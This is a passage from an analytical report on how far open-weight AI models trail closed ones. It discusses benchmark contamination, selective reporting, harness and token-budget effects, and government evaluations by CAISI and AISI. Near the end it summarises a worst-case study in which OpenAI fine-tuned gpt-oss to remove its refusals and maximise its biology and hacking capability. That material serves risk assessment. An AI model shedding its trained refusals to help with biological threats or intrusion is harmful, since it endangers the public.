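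V4 Pro is hard to summarize in a single score. CAISI rates it level with GPT-5 overall, but on all four benchmarks that appear in both CAISI's December 2025 and May 2026 tables, V4 Pro's score in May is higher than GPT-5's in December. On SWE-Bench Verified, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5 scored 63%. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two tables, but if the results are comparable, GPT-5 must have been better at something else to match V4 Pro overall.

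The overall result then depends on how much weight each skill gets. Averaging the percentages in CAISI's table under different weights gives a rough picture of this. These averages are not IRT scores and do not convert into months, but they show which tests affect the result most.

| Weighting | V4 Pro behind Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro behind GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal domains, as CAISI has it | 8 points | 20 points |
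| Equal benchmarks | 5 points | 14 points |
| Equal domains, without cyber and abstract reasoning | 2 points | 9 points |
| Science and mathematics only | 2 points ahead | 4 points |
| Cyber and software only | 12 points | 30 points |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 under every weighting, but it can be ahead of Opus 4.6 or well behind it.

CAISI's next evaluation shows how much this can matter. In July it found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model four months newer than GPT-5. Yet CAISI gives scores for both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on eight tests, and the two models are within about two percentage points of each other on seven of them. GLM-5.2 is seven points ahead on the eighth, a hacking benchmark called CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2 from the results table and added a new hacking benchmark, ExploitBench. Most of GLM-5.2's apparent four-month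 advance over V4 Pro probably comes from hacking skill, the change of tests, or both.

No way of weighting skills in a capability index is neutral. According to Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index weights knowledge work, coding, science and a general category at a quarter each, so hacking has no weight of its own. A government worried about cyberattacks would be better off with a scale that measures only hacking skill. CAISI fits one, and Epoch AI has another, which Barry uses to compare open and closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

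### Separate benchmarks for each era

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that it is a mistake to judge all historical models by one set of benchmarks. People design a benchmark to separate the models of their time, developers improve their scores until it saturates, and then people lose interest in it. Similarly, Lambert says the focus of benchmarking shifts about every 12 to 18 months.

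SemiAnalysis divided AI development since 2022 into three eras: early scaling from 2022, reasoning from 2024, and agentic from 2025, when models began to carry out long tasks with tools. It chose benchmarks typical of each era. The first set includes school mathematics problems and short programming exercises, and the latest covers software engineering, web research and customer service in banking. On each benchmark, it set the era's best result to 100 and scored the other models relative to that. It then averaged each model's scores, weighting the benchmarks equally.

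SemiAnalysis then timed how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. In the first era, this was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 75.7. No open model matched it until Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 in July 2024, almost 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo's release. In the second era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. SemiAnalysis concludes that the time to catch up halves with each era.

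The approach suits the question of how long a new kind of capability stays exclusive to closed models, because older tests cannot dilute the result. The halving of the catch-up time is less convincing. It rests on only three eras, and the last figure depends on measuring from Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis chose because experts regard it as the first reliable agent. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Measuring from GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time fell by less than a third between the second and third eras. The method also cannot show whether the capability difference has grown since 2023, because scores from different eras are not directly comparable.

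SemiAnalysis doubts that its composite fully reflects usefulness. Kimi K3 scores higher on it than Claude Fable 5, but the firm's staff prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

### Objections to CAISI's result

Brand and Lambert (2026) published the most detailed criticism in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, two weeks after the V4 Pro evaluation. They attribute the large difference in scores to the same three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and used IRT to estimate the rest. PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. They also object to CAISI's simple harness, which is a separate problem from how to combine the scores. Brand, who wrote most of the passage, thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does. Brand later helped SemiAnalysis choose its models and benchmarks,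 so the two alternatives to CAISI's view are not fully independent.

Brand and Lambert are right that the result depends heavily on a few benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each account for a whole domain, and without those two domains V4 Pro's simple average is nearly equal to Opus 4.6's. It is less clear that this makes the eight-month figure wrong. They say the gap on the ECI has stayed between three and seven months since DeepSeek-R1. But the September ECI scores, which use different tests and weights, also place V4 Pro just below GPT-5, though their margin of error allows a lag of about five months.

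Others suspect that national interest influences CAISI's findings. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News gave two explanations for V4 Pro's weak results on tests the commenter described as CAISI's own. The charitable one is that DeepSeek had tuned the model for public benchmarks. The other is that the US government had found American models best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". The suspicion is understandable because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and its tasks include assessing the state of international AI competition. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

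The comment overstates how much of the evidence is secret. It counts CTF-Archive-Diamond as private, but CAISI's July report describes CTF-Archive as public, and the challenges come from a platform that Arizona State University developed. The ARC Prize Foundation, a separate organisation, supplies the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. PortBench is therefore the only one of the nine benchmarks that outsiders cannot run at all. Without it, V4 Pro's plain average trails Opus 4.6's by seven points instead of eight, and GPT-5.5's by 17 instead of 20.

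CAISI also published results that favour DeepSeek. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and performance, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. CAISI also rated an American model, Opus 4.6, lower than Epoch AI did. CAISI put it about halfway between GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, whereas Epoch AI put it more than two-thirds of the way up, though with wide margins of error.

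Fixing the list of tests in advance stops an evaluator from dropping results it dislikes, but not from choosing tests on which it expects one side to do badly. A second evaluator with different interests is therefore a better safeguard. CAISI had one in July 2026, when it tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also placed the model significantly below the most recent American ones. However, it covered only cyber skills, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error was wider than the other models'.

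## Benchmark contamination and selective reporting

Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag differ, with one putting it at two months and another at eight. One possible reason is that DeepSeek had tuned the model, deliberately or not, for well-known public tests. If open developers do this more than closed ones, estimates based on public tests understate the gap.

### Four ways a score can mislead

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because people discuss public tests in blog posts and copy them into datasets, which developers then collect with other web data. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out.

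A developer can train towards a known test without leaked questions. If customers pay attention to a particular coding benchmark, the developer can write thousands of similar practice tasks. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that developers also have an incentive to keep adjusting prompts and settings when a test is widely watched. The score goes up, but the improvement may not carry over to other work.

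Selective reporting changes which results readers see without changing the model. A developer might run twenty tests and publish twelve, or try several versions of a model and publish the best result. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running many tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad.

Saturation makes a weaker model look about as good as a stronger one.

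Inflated scores only distort the gap if one side's scores are more inflated than the other's. Suppose the true capability difference is D, and inflation adds b<sub>C</sub> points to the best closed score and b<sub>O</sub> points to the best open score. Then

measured difference = D + b<sub>C</sub> − b<sub>O</sub>

If contamination inflates the scores of open and closed models equally, the measured gap between them doesn't change. So finding contamination in open models is not enough to show that the gap is larger than it looks, unless it also inflates their scores more than those of closed models. If the frontier climbs 14 ECI points a year, each point of extra inflation in open models' scores shortens the measured lag by about 26 days.

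### Looking for memorised answers

The cleanest way to detect contamination is to write a new test that is as hard as the old one and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. It used 1,205 new human-written problems, called GSM1k, that match GSM8k's in number of steps and size of answer.

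They also checked that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two older language models that could not have trained on GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families and some Llama models, most of them open-weight, seemed to have overfitted to GSM8k, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. But in 2024 the closed models were also the strongest. Mistral Large, a proprietary model, was the only one in the Mistral family with no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubted that Mistral had taken special care to avoid contamination in just one model. They thought it more likely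 that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has memorised the old ones. If so, these results are a poor guide to today's best open models.

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of software tests, has the same difficulty. It looks for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public code projects, with fixes that are also public. The researchers first give a model the beginning of an unusual piece of code that recurs within a project. If the model completes enough of these pieces exactly, the project was probably in its training data. They then check whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. If so, they treat the task as contaminated.

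Only 174 of the 500 tasks remained for Claude 4 models. The success rates of the ten best submissions fell by 5% to 12% of their original values. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because the remaining tasks were harder. Of these, 15% would take a person more than an hour, compared with 9% of the full set.

The drops were larger on the Java tasks that Wu and colleagues examined in Multi-SWE-bench, a similar test. Among the top ten submissions, the two using open-weight models lost 56% (Llama 4) and 32% (DeepSeek-R1), while those using closed models lost 10% to 33%. Llama 4 solved only four of the uncontaminated tasks, so its figure is very uncertain. Higher-scoring and newer models generally lost less. On SWE-bench Verified, the drop shrank from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for one from 2025. Here too, it is hard to tell whether a model lost more because it was open or because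 it was weak.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, compared two closed and four open-weight models. They hid a word or a wrong answer option in 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and asked the models to fill it in. They found signs of memorisation at similar rates in both groups, on 66% and 73% of the questions for the closed models and 70% to 77% for the open ones.

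Rewording the questions had more uneven effects. On 100 other questions, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 each lost 14.6 percentage points when the wording became indirect, while GPT-4o's score did not fall. But GPT-4o had written the new versions, which may have given it an advantage. Its score rose by 9 points on a set of plain paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so something may have been wrong with the set-up. I would put little weight on the rewording result.

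Closed models are harder to check for contamination because their developers do not disclose the training data. Researchers can try to infer from a model's output whether it was trained on a text, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which such signals were weak for modern models. The published evidence may therefore understate contamination in closed models.

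### Test questions in other words

Developers usually filter test questions out of training data by searching for matching strings of text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that this method misses nearly all the passages that pose the same problem in different words. They searched the published training data of Olmo 3, including all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the much larger amount of text from the first stage.

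Even so, they found reworded duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of a set of CodeForces programming competition problems. They also reproduced filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team had described, none of which removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The Olmo team had even missed exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and has since corrected this.

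Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half it had not seen. With duplicates at roughly the rate they estimated for real training data, four in every 10,000 items, accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. They got similar gains with Qwen models. Accuracy did not rise on a related test, but Olmo 3 did so badly on that test that the comparison was not very informative. The effect also varied between benchmarks.

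This weakens the protection that comes from keeping part of a test secret. If the public questions are similar enough to the secret ones, practising on the public ones can raise the score on both. But this is no reason to think that open models benefit more, since closed developers' filters also missed the duplicates.

### Public and private tests compared

*How far behind are open models?*, which Ihle (2026) announced on May 28, is the most direct attempt to measure how contamination affects the gap. It uses about 110 threshold crossings by open models on 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight that count as private. Open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on the public ones. In both groups, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

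Because the two groups have no benchmarks in common, their similar trends are some evidence that the gap really widened. The difference in level matters more to a regulator. The researchers conclude that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. They suspect that open developers filter test questions out of their training data less thoroughly, tune their models towards the tests, or both.

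An earlier analysis, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, found a long lag on WeirdML alone. In 2025, 11 months after OpenAI released o1-preview, open models had still not caught up with it.

But the public and private tests also differ in who ran them. The researchers checked the source of every score and found that only three of the nine public tests had a single independent evaluator run every model under comparable conditions. Four others relied largely on scores submitted by developers or other people. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, every open model that was the first to cross a threshold had a self-reported score. Favourable settings and selective reporting could therefore shorten the lag measured on public tests, even without contamination.

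The tests also measure different skills. Open models were furthest behind on reasoning, and all three reasoning tests were private. In April 2026, Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* that open models were very far behind on a few unusual tests, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but unexpectedly strong on "countless random benchmarks". WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 are both among the study's eight private tests.

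Several other weaknesses probably make the private lag too long:

- Closed models get more chances to cross a threshold first by luck, a bias known as the winner's curse.
- Evaluators often run open models through outside hosts that promise not to keep the questions, and a faulty host can lower a model's score.
- Some "private" questions have reached closed developers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation sends its semi-private questions to closed developers' servers when it tests their models.
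- Many private tests have few recent results for open models. A commenter pointed out that the latest one in the ARC-AGI-2 data was Kimi K2.5, from January.

The last problem could matter a lot. CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 46% on ARC-AGI-2, but the researchers left this score out because CAISI's settings differed from the official ones. Replying to the commenter, one of the researchers agreed that an official score of 40% would have added lags of about five months and of eight to nine months, and said that more scores like that could affect the results.

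The researchers discarded crossings where an untested model would probably have changed the lag significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to include more data.

I think 8 to 10 months is more likely to overstate the lag on these skills than to understate it. The researchers speculate that the gap in real work is even larger, because closed developers have more business customers and focus less on benchmarks. That is plausible, but their data cannot show it.

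Other new or private tests give mixed results. Epoch AI's September 2026 test on furniture assembly, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, put open models about seven months behind closed ones. Epoch AI's average gap for general capability was four months in May. But the furniture test measures reasoning about photographs, which is a narrow skill, so contamination may not explain the difference.

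Another approach is to use tasks that did not exist when developers trained the models. *BioStudyBench* (2026) has 25 tasks from biomedical studies published after the models' training data ended. With access to the data and tools, closed models passed 89% of tasks on average and open ones 70%. The open average includes a small model, Qwen3.8 27B, which passed 56%. The best open model, GLM-5.3, passed 81% and the best closed ones passed 95%, a difference of only three or four tasks.

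Open models can also do well on questions they are unlikely to have seen. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested twenty models on questions about company reports. The creator of the questions had kept them off the public web. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 came third.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2 compares the open model's results on public tests with its results on a private one. Z.ai, the developer, had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it did not have to send its private questions to Z.ai or an outside host. As with V4 Pro, it checked its set-up by reproducing the developer's published scores, here on two public tests. It accessed the closed models through cloud services, with system-level safeguards off.

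| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench | Public | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
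| PortBench | Private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 is level with Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond but 19 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI calls uncontaminated. Saturation explains at least part of this contrast, because GPQA Diamond is too easy to separate these models, whether or not any of them was trained on its questions. Even Mythos Preview beats GLM-5.2 by only 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond, and the margins of error are about two points.

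SWE-Bench Verified is a fairer comparison because it also tests software engineering. Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by 12 points there, compared with 19 on PortBench, but a one-point difference changes the odds of success more near the top of the scale. Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench. GLM-5.2 therefore does much worse on the private test relative to GPT-5.5, but not relative to Opus 4.8. Contamination may be part of the reason, but GPT-5.5 may also be unusually good at the kind of work in PortBench.

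The result still counts against Z.ai's claim. Opus 4.6, which is older than the two models Z.ai named, scored 60% on PortBench in CAISI's May table. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, which puts it six months behind. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Because the hacking tests are public, the shorter lag there is consistent with public tests overstating open models' abilities, but it could equally reflect Z.ai's strength in that area.

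### Advantages for closed developers

Some distortions favour closed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data on 243 models and about two million comparisons to study Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A few developers could test many versions of a model in private and withdraw the scores they did not like. If a developer entered 27 equally good versions, chance alone would put the highest score about two standard errors above the true score.

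Closed developers also received more Arena data on what users ask and prefer. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together got about 30%. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of such data by training a model on different mixtures. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own open-weight models in Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome.

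Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released the open-weight Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena team's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the version it submitted was customised for human preference. Private testing could therefore also help developers of open models, if they are large enough to use it.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied that the site favoured large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that Cohere had tested nine models before release that year. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy from April 2026, still lets developers test several versions privately. But a score now stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model, which should limit the benefit of a lucky early result. Arena still shares conversations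 from private tests with developers, so their data advantage may remain.

Closed models have also memorised public tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some tasks. OpenAI tested no open-weight models, so this does not show whether open or closed models are more contaminated.

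The other reason was that many of the tasks were faulty. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required, for example, a function name that wasn't in the task description. A model trained on the original fix may use that name anyway.

The faulty tasks OpenAI found make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. In CAISI's table, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview score 87% and 90%, while GLM-5.2 scores 75%. Good guesses or partly passed tests may explain the scores above 84%, but memorisation could too. If it does, this public benchmark overstates the gap between open and closed models.

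OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

### Whether to correct for the bias

The errors push the measured gap in both directions.

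| Source of error | Effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|
| Open developers tune more heavily for public tests | Too small |
| Open developers report their own scores selectively | Too small, unless closed developers do the same |
| Tests are saturated | Too small |
| Closed models have memorised public answers | Too large |
| Closed developers have seen "private" questions | Too large |
| Closed developers get more private trials and user data | Too large, mainly on Arena |
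| First scores are lucky, or hosts run open models badly | Too large |

On balance, public tests probably make the gap look too small. The forum study, Epoch AI's experience with private questions and CAISI's PortBench results all support this, although none of them isolates the effect of contamination. The size of the bias is much less certain.

Multiplying lags from public tests by a fixed factor of 1.8 comes close to CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 but not for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The factor is the ratio between the midpoints of the forum study's two ranges, nine and five months. yaroslavvb put GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which becomes 6.1 months, almost exactly CAISI's figure. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag of 2.2 months on the same index becomes four months, but CAISI estimated eight, which would require a factor of 3.6.

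The same multiplier would also be wrong for Epoch AI's four-month average, because the ECI already includes private tests such as FrontierMath. A multiplier estimated in May 2026 could soon be out of date if developers change how they filter data or which tests they train for.

I don't think a general correction factor is defensible. It is better to report lags on public and private tests separately and to say who ran each test. For GLM-5.2, the available estimates of the lag range from about three and a half months to seven. If a decision to restrict a model depends on where in that range the true lag falls, the regulator needs a new test of the capability it is worried about.

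## Elicitation and unequal test conditions

A new test can still mislead a regulator if the testers elicit one model's abilities more fully than the other's. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. The evaluator changes the wording of a task, the tools or the settings, checks the score, and tries again. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, warns that too little effort hides a model's abilities, while too much adjustment to the test's own questions produces a score that the model cannot repeat on new ones. As with contamination, such errors distort the gap only if they affect one side more than the other.

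### Prompts and harnesses

For mathematics, Z.ai recommends a short prompt that asks its model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI used this prompt on its three mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored about 98% on one of these tests, so losing five points would more than triple its error rate.

A harness can have a much larger effect. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified in OpenAI's own tests but 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses a generic harness. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) found in the leaderboard's logs that the model had tried 860 times to edit files with a tool that the harness did not provide, evidently one it had learned to use in training. Mavrin then built a harness for the smaller gpt-oss-20b that supplied the familiar tools and kept messages in the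 model's training format. The model scored 60.4%, close to OpenAI's published 60.7%.

Mavrin did not rerun the larger model, so attributing its 36-point shortfall to the harness is an inference, but a good one. The obvious alternative is that the leaderboard used a lower reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model reasons before it acts. But according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model scored 47.9% even at its lowest setting, which suggests that lower effort alone does not explain the shortfall.

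Effects this large seem to come mainly from a poor fit between the harness and the model or the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Differences between harnesses that all work properly are often smaller. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for Kimi K3 and two other models in three harnesses. The choice of model explained nine times as much of the variation as the choice of harness. The harness mostly affected token use, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

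The fit between model and harness is a particular problem when comparing models from different developers, because each developer builds its own harness. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, reports success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight GLM-5.1 in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
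| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 92.3% | 69.8% |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 78.5% | 78.1% |

The closed model, Opus, leads by 14 points in Claude Code and trails by eight in the other harness. Even comparing both models in the same harness could therefore support either conclusion, depending on the harness. Anyone who wanted the best from Opus would run it in Claude Code, so the 14-point lead is the better estimate of the difference.

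The evidence is mixed on whether generic harnesses hurt open models more than closed ones. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing only the harness moved Kimi K2 Thinking's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points, and GPT-5's by up to 11. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which used 36 long AI research tasks, switching from Claude Code to the developer's own harness raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's average score by 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.5's by 0.019. The models' ranking did not change. But on *PolyWorkBench*, Opus's score varied across the four harnesses, while GLM-5.1's stayed almost the same. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covered ten models and seven harnesses, weaker models were more sensitive to the harness under one scoring rule, but not when only full marks counted.

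A stable average score can also hide changes that matter to a regulator. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a different harness can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. If the regulator is concerned about a handful of dangerous tasks, the evaluator has to check the results for each of them.

### Token budgets and repeated attempts

An agent stops when it reaches its token limit, even if it was about to succeed. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25%. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, frontier models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With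 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours.

Newer models gained the most from larger token budgets, so a tight limit probably makes the newest closed models' capability lead look smaller than it is. The lag in months is less sensitive to the limit. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same earlier closed models.

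CAISI allowed a million tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. It counts input tokens at a discount, so these limits are not directly comparable with AISI's. CAISI says its token budget is one likely reason its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also make scores stop rising, so a plateau does not prove that the model has reached its limit.

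The number of attempts matters because some users need only one success. Evaluators write pass@k for the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 20% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 12 attempts is 1 − 0.8<sup>12</sup>, or 93%. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the benefit is smaller. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, allow for this with an extra parameter, α:

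pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k<sup>α</sup></sup>

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α is 1 if the attempts are independent. If α were 0.5, the chance of at least one success in the example would be 54%. Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to a version of gpt-oss and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

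Price affects how many runs a user can afford. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a user can make about 70 times as many runs with the open model for the same money. Whether the extra runs help depends on α, because a model that fails at the same step every time won't succeed by running again.

Results from only a few attempts are also noisy. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks in one run and 13 in an identical rerun. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* rightly noted that one completed attempt did not establish how reliably the model could complete the attack.

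### Hosting and numerical precision

Companies that host open models use different settings. Some store each weight with fewer digits (quantisation), which saves memory but can make the model worse. NAAIMES warns that hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

CAISI ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit original, because Z.ai seemed to serve the 8-bit version to its own users. CAISI compared its results on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026 with Z.ai's published scores and found no significant loss in performance. This is only weak evidence that the 8-bit version performs as well on long agent tasks, where small errors have more chances to accumulate.

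A model's score can differ between evaluations for unknown reasons. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report, with a standard error of about one point. TechInformed reported its score as 24% when covering the Kimi K3 assessment.

### Refusals and the asymmetry in government tests

A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training that stopped the refusals and made it better at biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of 20%.

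CAISI turned off the system-level safeguards on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview for its capability tests, but left the refusals that developers had trained into every model. Filters and account controls would have interfered with measurement, and the open model, GLM-5.2, had none on CAISI's servers, so turning them off made the comparison more even. It also meant that CAISI measured more capability than the public can get from the closed models. For GLM-5.2, CAISI measured less than a determined user could get, because users can retrain the open model but not the closed ones.

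AISI did no elicitation specific to the open models it tested either, and thinks its set-up "slightly" underestimates them. The effect of refusals seems small for hacking, since GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks in CAISI's separate test of safeguards. The effect can be much larger in biology, as gpt-oss's zero score shows.

The public version of a closed model can be a good deal less useful than the version in a government test. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a software team whose request for a security scan of its own product triggered Fable 5's safeguards. Which version to test depends on the question:

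| Question | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What do approved defenders have that attackers lack? | System-level safeguards off | After tuning that an attacker could afford |
| What would a public account add for an attacker? | Public version, safeguards on | After tuning that an attacker could afford |
| What would ordinary users lose if the closed model disappeared? | Public version, safeguards on | As released |

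CAISI's test conditions are closest to those in the first row, though not identical. They probably make the defenders' lead look somewhat larger than it is.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to measure how capable an attacker could make it in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. Earlier open releases had come with figures on how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that such figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify. They therefore took a near-final version of the model and trained it further to be as capable as possible in both fields. They called this malicious fine-tuning and kept the resulting models private.

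The imagined attacker had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI played this attacker using its own best training methods. For biology, it trained the model on expert material and on searching the web. For hacking, it used 264 practice challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. In each challenge, the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden string of text.

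The main closed model used for comparison was a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse biology questions. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The open models used for comparison, in biology only, were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against open models |
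|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions on biological threats | Lower | Level with all three, within error |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Significantly above all three |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity group | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
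| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks, without hints | Both at zero | Not compared |

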